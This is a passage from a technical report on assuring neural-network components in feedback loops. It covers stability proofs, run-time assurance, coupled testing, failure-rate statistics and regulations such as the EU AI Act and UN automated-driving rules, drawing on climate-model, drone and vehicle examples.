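| Wei and colleagues | Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Part of a box with positions within 0.3 to 0.4 m | 8 minutes |
| Wei and colleagues | Four-joint robot arm | 8 | Part of a box with joint positions within 0.5 to 0.6 | 9.5 hours |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Drone in three dimensions | 10 | Positions within 10 m, speeds within 5 m/s, tilt within 22.5° | 11 minutes, with training |

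The times for Wei and colleagues cover only the slowest check, which is that V falls. This check took about 19 times as long with four variables as with two, 38 times as long with six as with four, and 68 times as long with eight as with six, although the systems also differ in other ways.

The size of the certified region matters too. Figures from Wei and colleagues imply a certified volume of about 0.5 for the pole on a cart. The region certified in 2025 is roughly 600 times larger and took almost 6,000 times as long to verify, though the cart and the method were different.

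Harapanahalli and colleagues certified the most variables over a large region in only 11 minutes, probably in part because the drone's equations are nonlinear only in its thrust and two tilt angles. They split the region only along those two angles, which gave 100 boxes. But they didn't fully prove stability. They proved that two runs converge while both runs and the shortest path between them stay inside the region, but not that they stay there. In simulations, some runs left the region and came back. The proof also leaves out the limits that real motors place on the control inputs.

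The 2025 study shows how proof differs from sampling. Li and colleagues simulated more than a million runs of a drone with 12 state variables, starting from the estimated region, and every run reached the target. A search still often found states where V did not decrease. The controller may well be stable throughout the region, but Li and colleagues couldn't use V to prove it.

### From ten variables to a million

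The 200 km atmospheric model in the 2020 comparison of a neural network and a random forest has 13,824 columns. If each column had 30 layers with temperature, humidity and two wind components, the model would have about 1.7 million state variables, compared with 60 for a single 30-layer column with only temperature and humidity.

The method of Harapanahalli and colleagues needs 2ⁿ checks per box for n variables. That is 1,024 checks for ten variables, but about 10¹⁸ for 60, which would take more than 36 years per box at a billion checks per second.

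Methods that give up certainty can certify larger systems. *SCORE* (2026) used statistics on sampled states to certify a system with 500 variables in under ten minutes. That system was linear, though, so its eigenvalues would have shown directly whether it was stable, a test that isn't available for a turbulent atmosphere.

A narrower proof may be more realistic for climate models. Brenowitz and colleagues' wave analysis uses the network's slopes at one base state. Verified limits on those slopes could extend the calculation to every state in a box around that state. If the limits were tight enough, the result might rule out fast-growing waves near a typical tropical column, but it would not cover the full simulation.

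### Run-time assurance

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and prove something about the system around it. This is the idea behind the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001 and which engineers have since applied to aircraft and spacecraft. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, which normally acts
- a simpler backup controller with a proven safe region
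- a monitor that switches to the backup before the system leaves that region

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design because complete verification of realistic systems with learned components remains out of reach.

The first thing to prove is that the backup keeps the system safe from every state in its region, for example wherever V ≤ c. The second is that the monitor always switches in time. If V can rise by at most r per second under any action the network takes, and the backup needs τ seconds to take effect, the monitor must switch by the time

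V(x) = c − r·τ

With c = 1, r = 2 and τ = 0.1, the limit is 0.8. If an unmodelled delay makes the true τ 0.2 seconds, V can reach 1.2 before the backup acts, and the proof no longer applies. Errors in the measured state use up the margin in the same way.

The backup's safe region also limits how much the network can do, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Wei and colleagues certified a standard linear controller for the pole on a cart in only 0.19% of the box. With that backup, the monitor would override the network almost everywhere. Jäger and colleagues use several backups and construct the safe region during operation for the current conditions. In their tests, this kept a mobile robot safe under injected faults and also protected a robot steered by a behaviour-cloned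 network.

A second copy of the network is a poor backup, because both copies can fail on the same input. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours a backup that uses different algorithms or sensors.

The Simplex design fails without a known backup that can return the system to a safe state, or at least keep it in one. Accuracy alone is not enough, since even the exact solver in the stellar-collapse code doesn't return a distorted star to a realistic state. A conventional cloud scheme might work as a backup for some errors, but modellers haven't proved that it does in any region of states.

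### When the model is wrong

A long-standing objection is that a proof covers only the equations given to the verifier, not the real machine. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes an extreme case, a stability benchmark in which the "drone" was itself a small network trained to approximate a drone's motion. A proof for that benchmark doesn't apply to a real drone unless someone also bounds the approximation error.

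Robustness margins are the usual reply. Wei and colleagues add an unknown disturbance of limited size to the equations and require V to fall for every disturbance within the limit:

(rate of change of V in the model) + (largest increase the disturbance can cause) < 0

This has to hold everywhere in the region except close to the target. The real system then ends up near the target instead of exactly on it. The proof also applies to the real system if the model's errors stay within the limit. In the two-mode example, a learned slope that is off by at most 0.02 leaves 0.03 of the allowance for errors in the resolved dynamics.

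The margins in current proofs can be very small. The limit was a sideways acceleration of 0.003 m/s² (about 0.03% of gravity) for the six-variable drone and a force of 0.025 newtons (roughly the weight of a 2.5-gram object) for the eight-variable arm. Engineers would have to measure the real system to know whether its errors stay within such limits.

A margin for one kind of error may not cover another. Suppose the network in the two-mode example has exactly the right slope, but its output reaches the host eight steps late:

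x(t+1) = 1.10·x(t) − 0.15·x(t−8)

The loop now oscillates, and the oscillations grow by about 0.8% per step. A proof that assumed an immediate response would have missed this.

The objection is weaker for crashes in a climate model, because a proof could in principle use the exact equations in the host model's code. The proof would still have to account for rounding, since the same stellar-collapse network had very different survival times under two arithmetic routines.

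## What evidence should be required before deployment

Proofs are still out of reach for most systems that contain a learned component, so developers and regulators have to rely mainly on tests. The case against relying on offline tests alone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An offline test measures a component's error on states chosen in advance.
2. Inside a loop, the component's outputs change the states it meets.
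3. A loop can enlarge small errors or let them accumulate.
4. A good offline score therefore leaves the coupled behaviour open.

A component with a good offline score may work well in the loop, but the score doesn't guarantee it. One pair of components with the same score and very different behavior in the loop is enough to prove this, and Codevilla and colleagues found such a pair among their driving networks. The premises explain why such pairs exist and when to expect them.

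### Choosing better test states

Offline tests use given states by definition, but developers can choose those states well or badly. Guan and colleagues describe how the developers of ChauffeurNet, a driving network, added artificial disturbances to its training data to teach it how to recover. Developers can add such disturbances to test data too.

Covering the full range of each variable is not enough, because the data can still miss combinations of them. Sarauer and colleagues expected 12 days of January data to suffice for every season because cloud processes depend on local conditions, not the date. Their data ranged from 180 to 320 K and from dry to supersaturated air. But the coupled model matched July observations poorly, possibly because the data lacked some combinations of temperature and humidity.

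The states that the component's own errors create are harder to include, because developers have to do a coupled run to collect them.

### When a component has little influence

The premise about changing states is a matter of degree. Suppose the loop with the trusted component is contracting, so that the distance between two nearby runs shrinks by a factor ρ at every step. Now replace the trusted component with a network whose error never exceeds ε, and let k be the fraction of that error that reaches the next state. If both versions start from the same state, the distance between them satisfies

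distance(t+1) ≤ ρ·distance(t) + k·ε

and therefore never exceeds k·ε/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.95, ε = 1 and k = 0.01, the limit is 0.2. If the test data cover every state within 0.2 of the trusted run, and ε is the largest error anywhere in that region, an offline test is enough. With k = 1 the limit is 20, and few datasets extend that far from normal operation. A finite test set can only estimate the largest error, so in practice offline tests are at best nearly enough.

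The radiation networks of Krasnopolsky and colleagues seem to have been close to this favourable case, since the simulated climate hardly changed when the networks replaced the original schemes. At the extreme, k is zero, as with a network that turns finished simulation output into a rainfall map. Such a network can't disturb the simulation, so only external shift can make its offline score misleading.

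Even when the software has no feedback loop, people can create one. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of film recommendations, which gradually change what viewers like and therefore what the system has to predict next.

Developers can estimate a component's influence by adding artificial errors to the trusted component's output and measuring how far the system moves. The errors have to depend on the state. In the two-mode example, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015 on mode 2 would add only about 0.005 of variation. The network that ignores mode 2 has an equally small error offline, but its error grows with the mode. Multiplying the trusted output by factors between 0 and 1.5 would reveal this danger, while random noise would not.

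### Loops that damp errors

Many loops shrink errors, but the argument doesn't require every loop to amplify them. A small error that is always in the same direction can ruin a long run without growing exponentially, as in the stellar-collapse simulation that never crashed but lost a fifth of its central density.

Strong damping weakens the argument that offline tests are not enough. If the loop removes half of every disturbance at each step, a constant error of b shifts the state by only 2b, compared with 20b when the loop removes 5%. An offline test that bounds both the average bias and the slopes then provides much of the evidence needed.

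### Calibrating an offline score

Offline scores may become trustworthy once enough coupled runs have shown which scores go with stability. In the ICON experiments, all three networks with an R² above 0.74 completed ten simulated years, and none of the seven below it did. A team training another network of the same design for the same host model could reasonably use 0.74 as a first filter.

An offline threshold based on earlier coupled runs is reliable only to the extent that the new network resembles the networks in those runs. It may fail when the design changes, as it would have for Squeezeformer with extra inputs.

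### From climate models to safety at large

The argument applies to any feedback loop, but the failure rates do not. The 42.7% survival rate of the baseline networks in *Navigating the Noise* cannot be used to estimate how often a car or an insulin pump would fail.

The problem may be worse outside climate modelling. Climate modellers can detect slow drift by running the trusted scheme from the same starting state and comparing the results, but a hospital can't observe how the same patient would have fared without the component. A crashed simulation also wastes only computing time, so researchers could let hundreds of networks crash to learn from them.

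Failure rates from random tests don't describe a system under attack. Suppose one state in a million causes a failure. A test on 10,000 random states has about a 1% chance of including such a state, but an attacker who knows of one may be able to produce it at will. Climate models don't have this problem because nobody is trying to make them fail.

In other ways climate models may overstate the problem, because errors can last longer in them than in a system such as a car. A driver can correct a small steering error within seconds, and every trip ends. Excess water in the simulated stratosphere can remain for months, and nobody resets the simulation. The number of steps is not the main difference, since a car that updates its steering ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, about twice as many as a climate model with a 30-minute step takes in a year.

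Climate models also use the same network in many places at once. With 13,824 columns and a 30-minute step, the host model calls the network about 242 million times per simulated year. A mistake that happens once in 100 million calls would therefore occur more than twice a simulated year, and the winds can then spread the effects of that mistake to other columns. A large fleet of cars may make as many decisions, but one car's mistake seldom spreads to the rest.

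Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences. For a new application, it is more useful to estimate how strongly the component affects its later inputs and how long its errors persist than to ask whether the system resembles the atmosphere.

### A sequence of tests

The tests below are ordered roughly from cheapest and safest to most expensive and riskiest. A component that fails one test can be rejected before the next begins.

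| Stage | Faults it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests with slope checks | Large errors, bias, implausible responses to small changes | How the host reacts |
| Short coupled runs | Software errors and fast instabilities | Slow drift and rare states |
| Long runs over many seeds and starting states | Drift, occasional crashes, an unreliable training recipe | Conditions outside the simulated regime |
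| Runs in shifted regimes | Dependence on the training conditions | Errors in the simulator |
| Operation without authority | Sensor faults, delays, unfamiliar real inputs | Effects of the component's own actions |
| Limited authority with monitoring | Real reactions to the component's actions | Full authority and very rare failures |

Offline test data should come from different time periods than the training data. Neighbouring records from one simulation are often nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the training examples into the test set. Thümmler and Kuroda avoided this by assigning whole blocks of consecutive data to one set or the other. They also generated 4.3 million test records from a second simulation at higher resolution. The next step is a slope check, which compares how the network and the trusted component respond to small input changes and is used to find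 links between inputs and outputs that make no physical sense.

Before the first coupled run, developers need to know that the coupling software works. Thümmler and Kuroda rewrote their network in Fortran and compared it with the original on 50 records, where the outputs differed by at most 0.0000056. They could also set the network to return its inputs unchanged. If the simulation fails with this setting, the fault lies in the surrounding software. Switching on the network's outputs selectively then shows which one causes a crash.

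Long runs across many training seeds show how reliably the training recipe produces good networks, which matters whenever the team retrains. To approve a particular network, however, the team needs many long runs of that same network from different starting states.

Developers should test the same network they will deploy. Sarauer and colleagues kept three of their 12 days of simulation data for offline testing, then retrained the final network on all 12. This made the most of scarce data but left no held-out days from that simulation for testing the final version. They did test that version in a ten-year coupled run.

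Shifted regimes are changed conditions the system could plausibly face, such as a warmer sea, a new road layout or a slower sensor. Each one needs its own coupled runs, because a training method that helps in one regime can hurt in another. In the stellar-collapse code, dataset aggregation lengthened survival before core bounce but shortened it afterwards.

### Why operation without authority is still an offline test

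Before letting a network control a system, developers often run it in shadow mode beside the existing controller. The network receives live inputs and the software records its outputs, but nothing acts on them.

Running the network on the real system while the existing controller stays in control can expose a dirty camera, a late signal or weather that the training data lacked. But because the existing controller still determines every state the network encounters, the test measures the network's average error over that controller's states, as an offline test does, only with newer data.

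In the two-mode example, the network that ignores mode 2 could run in shadow mode for a million steps without raising an alarm, because the true cloud process would keep mode 2 small and R² would stay almost perfect. Mode 2 would start to grow only once the network replaced the true process.

Longer shadow operation can't fix this, but developers can use its records to set up a coupled test. They can load a recorded moment into a simulator, give the network control and simulate what happens next. For a car, the most useful moments are probably those where the network would have acted differently from the human driver.

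### Raising authority in steps

Limited authority means that the network's outputs take effect, but only within bounds. It might supply part of each command, drive only at low speed, or control one machine out of many. This is the first stage in which the real system reacts to the network.

Success with a small share of control doesn't guarantee success with a larger one. Suppose that, for mode 2 in the same example, the network supplies a share a of the output and the true process supplies the rest. Each step then multiplies the mode by

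1.10 − 0.15·(1 − a) = 0.95 + 0.15·a

The loop is stable as long as the authority a is below one third. Disturbances die out at 30% authority, where the factor is 0.995, but grow at 40%, where it is 1.01.

Measuring how quickly the loop recovers from disturbances can give a warning before it becomes unstable. When the learned component has no authority, a disturbance halves in about 14 steps, but at 30% authority it takes about 138. A team that watched only for crashes would miss this slowdown. The method works best if the team raises authority in small increments and adds small, safe disturbances at each one.

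### How many runs are enough

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Thirty runs without a failure give a 95% upper confidence limit of 9.5% on the failure rate, so the true rate could still be almost one in ten. To bring the limit down to 1%, a team needs 299 runs without a failure. If one run fails, it needs 473 runs in total.

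A good component can miss this standard by chance. A component that fails in 0.5% of runs, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A team should therefore plan for more runs and decide in advance how many failures it will accept.

The calculation also requires the runs to be independent. The stellar-collapse simulation contains no random numbers, and when Thümmler and Kuroda repeated a run five times, all five lasted exactly the same number of steps, so they count as one run. Runs that start from neighbouring days of the same weather may count as more than one, but not as fully independent runs.

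Test results can also mislead if a team tests several networks and keeps one that passes. A network with a true failure rate of 10% has about a 4% chance of passing all 30 runs. If a team tests 20 such networks, the chance that at least one passes is about 58%. The team should choose its network with one set of runs and then test it on a new set.

Each limit applies only to runs of the tested length. Three hundred one-year simulations can't show that a network will stay stable for a century, because slow drift may take decades to cause a failure. Short runs can also make a weak standard look strict. A 1% failure rate per one-hour drive means one failure for every 100 hours of driving. Showing that a car fails less than once in a million hours would take about three million hours without a failure, or 1,000 cars driving day and night for 125 days.

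Counting runs on real roads is not practical for very rare failures, so developers have to combine it with simulation, limits on the network's control authority and, where possible, proofs about a backup controller.

### Wrong simulators, expensive runs and hidden drift

Passing a coupled test doesn't prove that a component is safe, because the simulator can be wrong. A network may pass because the simulated drivers are unrealistically polite, or fail because of a fault in the simulated traffic. These errors aren't a reason to prefer offline tests, because a replay test is also a simulation, one that assumes the component has no effect on anything. That assumption is certainly false for a component that steers a car, while a model of how other drivers react may be roughly right.

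Developers can reduce dependence on one simulator by varying its uncertain parts. If other drivers' reaction times are uncertain, the network should pass with both fast and slow reactions. Developers can also repeat some simulated scenarios on a test track and compare the results.

Computing time is a more practical objection. The coupled runs in the contest follow-up took about 43 hours of GPU time per network. At that rate, 299 runs would need about 12,700 hours, or 53 days on ten processors. That is a lot for a small research group but little for a developer of safety-critical equipment. The 1.25 km climate simulation of Klocke and colleagues used that many processor-hours in under 40 minutes, though on different processors.

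The third objection is that a component can finish every run without crashing while its behaviour slowly gets worse. Coupled tests therefore need a limit on error as well as on crashes, and the team should set both limits before seeing the results. Where a trusted reference exists, the error is the distance from it.

On the road there is no such reference, so engineers look for warning signs that come before accidents. A European Commission document, summarized by the vehicle-rules tracker GlobalAutoRegs, reports tests of several signs on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. But the recordings come from human drivers, and automated cars may get into dangerous situations in other ways.

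### Frozen networks under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Its main safety duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those in medical devices or critical infrastructure. They don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws.

These duties are not yet in effect. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026). The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write the technical standards on how to comply.

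The EU AI Act's clause on feedback loops, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they enter service. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The clause does not cover networks with fixed parameters, but these can also cause self-induced shift, which requires only that the states change. Most of the networks that crashed climate models had fixed parameters.

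Other provisions partly fill the gap:

- Article 15 also requires every high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle and to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems.
- The European Commission's *Article 10* page includes a duty to examine training and test data for harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This covers frozen networks, but it concerns the data and not the behaviour of the running system.
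- Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, developers must test a system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The tests may take place in real-world conditions but don't have to.

Nolte and colleagues argue that developers of frozen systems may still have to address feedback loops, because the loops can reduce accuracy and the Act requires consistent accuracy. This legal interpretation is sensible, but it does not specify how to test. A developer could set a 1% failure threshold and check it on replayed data, and the text of Article 9 does not expressly rule that out.

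They also interpret Article 15 as requiring a separate assessment of each component, with the whole system's performance derived by combining the results. This is harder to reconcile with the evidence, although they do recommend describing how the parts depend on each other. No combination of separate scores would have predicted that Brenowitz and Bretherton's network would be stable in a single column but crash in three dimensions.

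The coming standards could require closed-loop tests for any high-risk system whose outputs affect its later inputs, whether or not the system keeps learning after deployment.

### The UN rules on automated driving

Road transport has the closest thing to a legal requirement for closed-loop evidence. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved two sets of requirements for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials. In the track tests and trials, the system drives the vehicle, so its actions affect what it encounters next. Manufacturers must also show that their simulation tools are credible, and must keep monitoring the cars in service.

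The two sets have different legal force. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the EU, China, Japan and the United States took part in the consensus vote that settled the first, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, on 24 June. Each country then decides how to bring it into its own law. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations.

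The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to take effect within about a month of the June vote.

The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), combine vehicle tests with checks of the manufacturer's safety documents.

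The UN rules specify what kinds of evidence are needed but rarely how much. An automated system should drive at least as well as a competent human under these rules, but Sidley found no numerical performance limits in the draft. Manufacturers instead write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The safety case can include slope checks, run counts and recovery times, but a manufacturer could leave them out unless the approval authority asks for them.

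Details are still under discussion. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out in October 2026 that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment procedure. Japan proposed studying whether systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task need their own requirements.

### Voluntary standards and aviation guidance

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design is inadequate, as when a camera system misjudges an unusual truck. Developers must look for dangerous situations, including ones they don't yet know about, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. In practice they need tests in which the vehicle drives, but the standard lets them choose their mix of methods.

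ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI components in road vehicles, with more attention to data, training and monitoring after release. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centers on a safety case and doesn't prescribe specific tests or a pass mark. Under both standards, closed-loop tests are an obvious way to support claims about a closed-loop system, but how many to run depends on the developer's argument.

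The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a second version of its machine-learning guidance in 2024, covering models whose parameters are fixed before approval, which the AI Act's feedback clause leaves out. Developers verify the trained model, then the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware, and then the system that contains it. The last step can include closed-loop tests, but the guidance sets no general number of runs.

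| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Closed-loop evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Not expressly required |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Required through vehicle tests |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Established; countries decide how to adopt it | Required through track and road tests |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Objection period runs to the end of January 2027 | Required through track and road tests |
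| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Needed in practice; methods left open |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Voluntary | Depends on the safety argument |
| EASA guidance | Not binding | Possible within system-level verification |

### Updates after approval

Most learned components change after release because developers retrain them on new data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that carmakers manage AI through audited company procedures, so they would not need a new approval for each model update. That would make it easier to release corrections quickly.

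In climate models, networks trained the same way and with almost the same offline score can differ in whether they crash the simulation, so approval of one version is weak evidence that the next is safe. A workable compromise might allow updates without a new approval only if the manufacturer repeats a fixed set of coupled tests for every new version of the network or the software around it, and reports the results.
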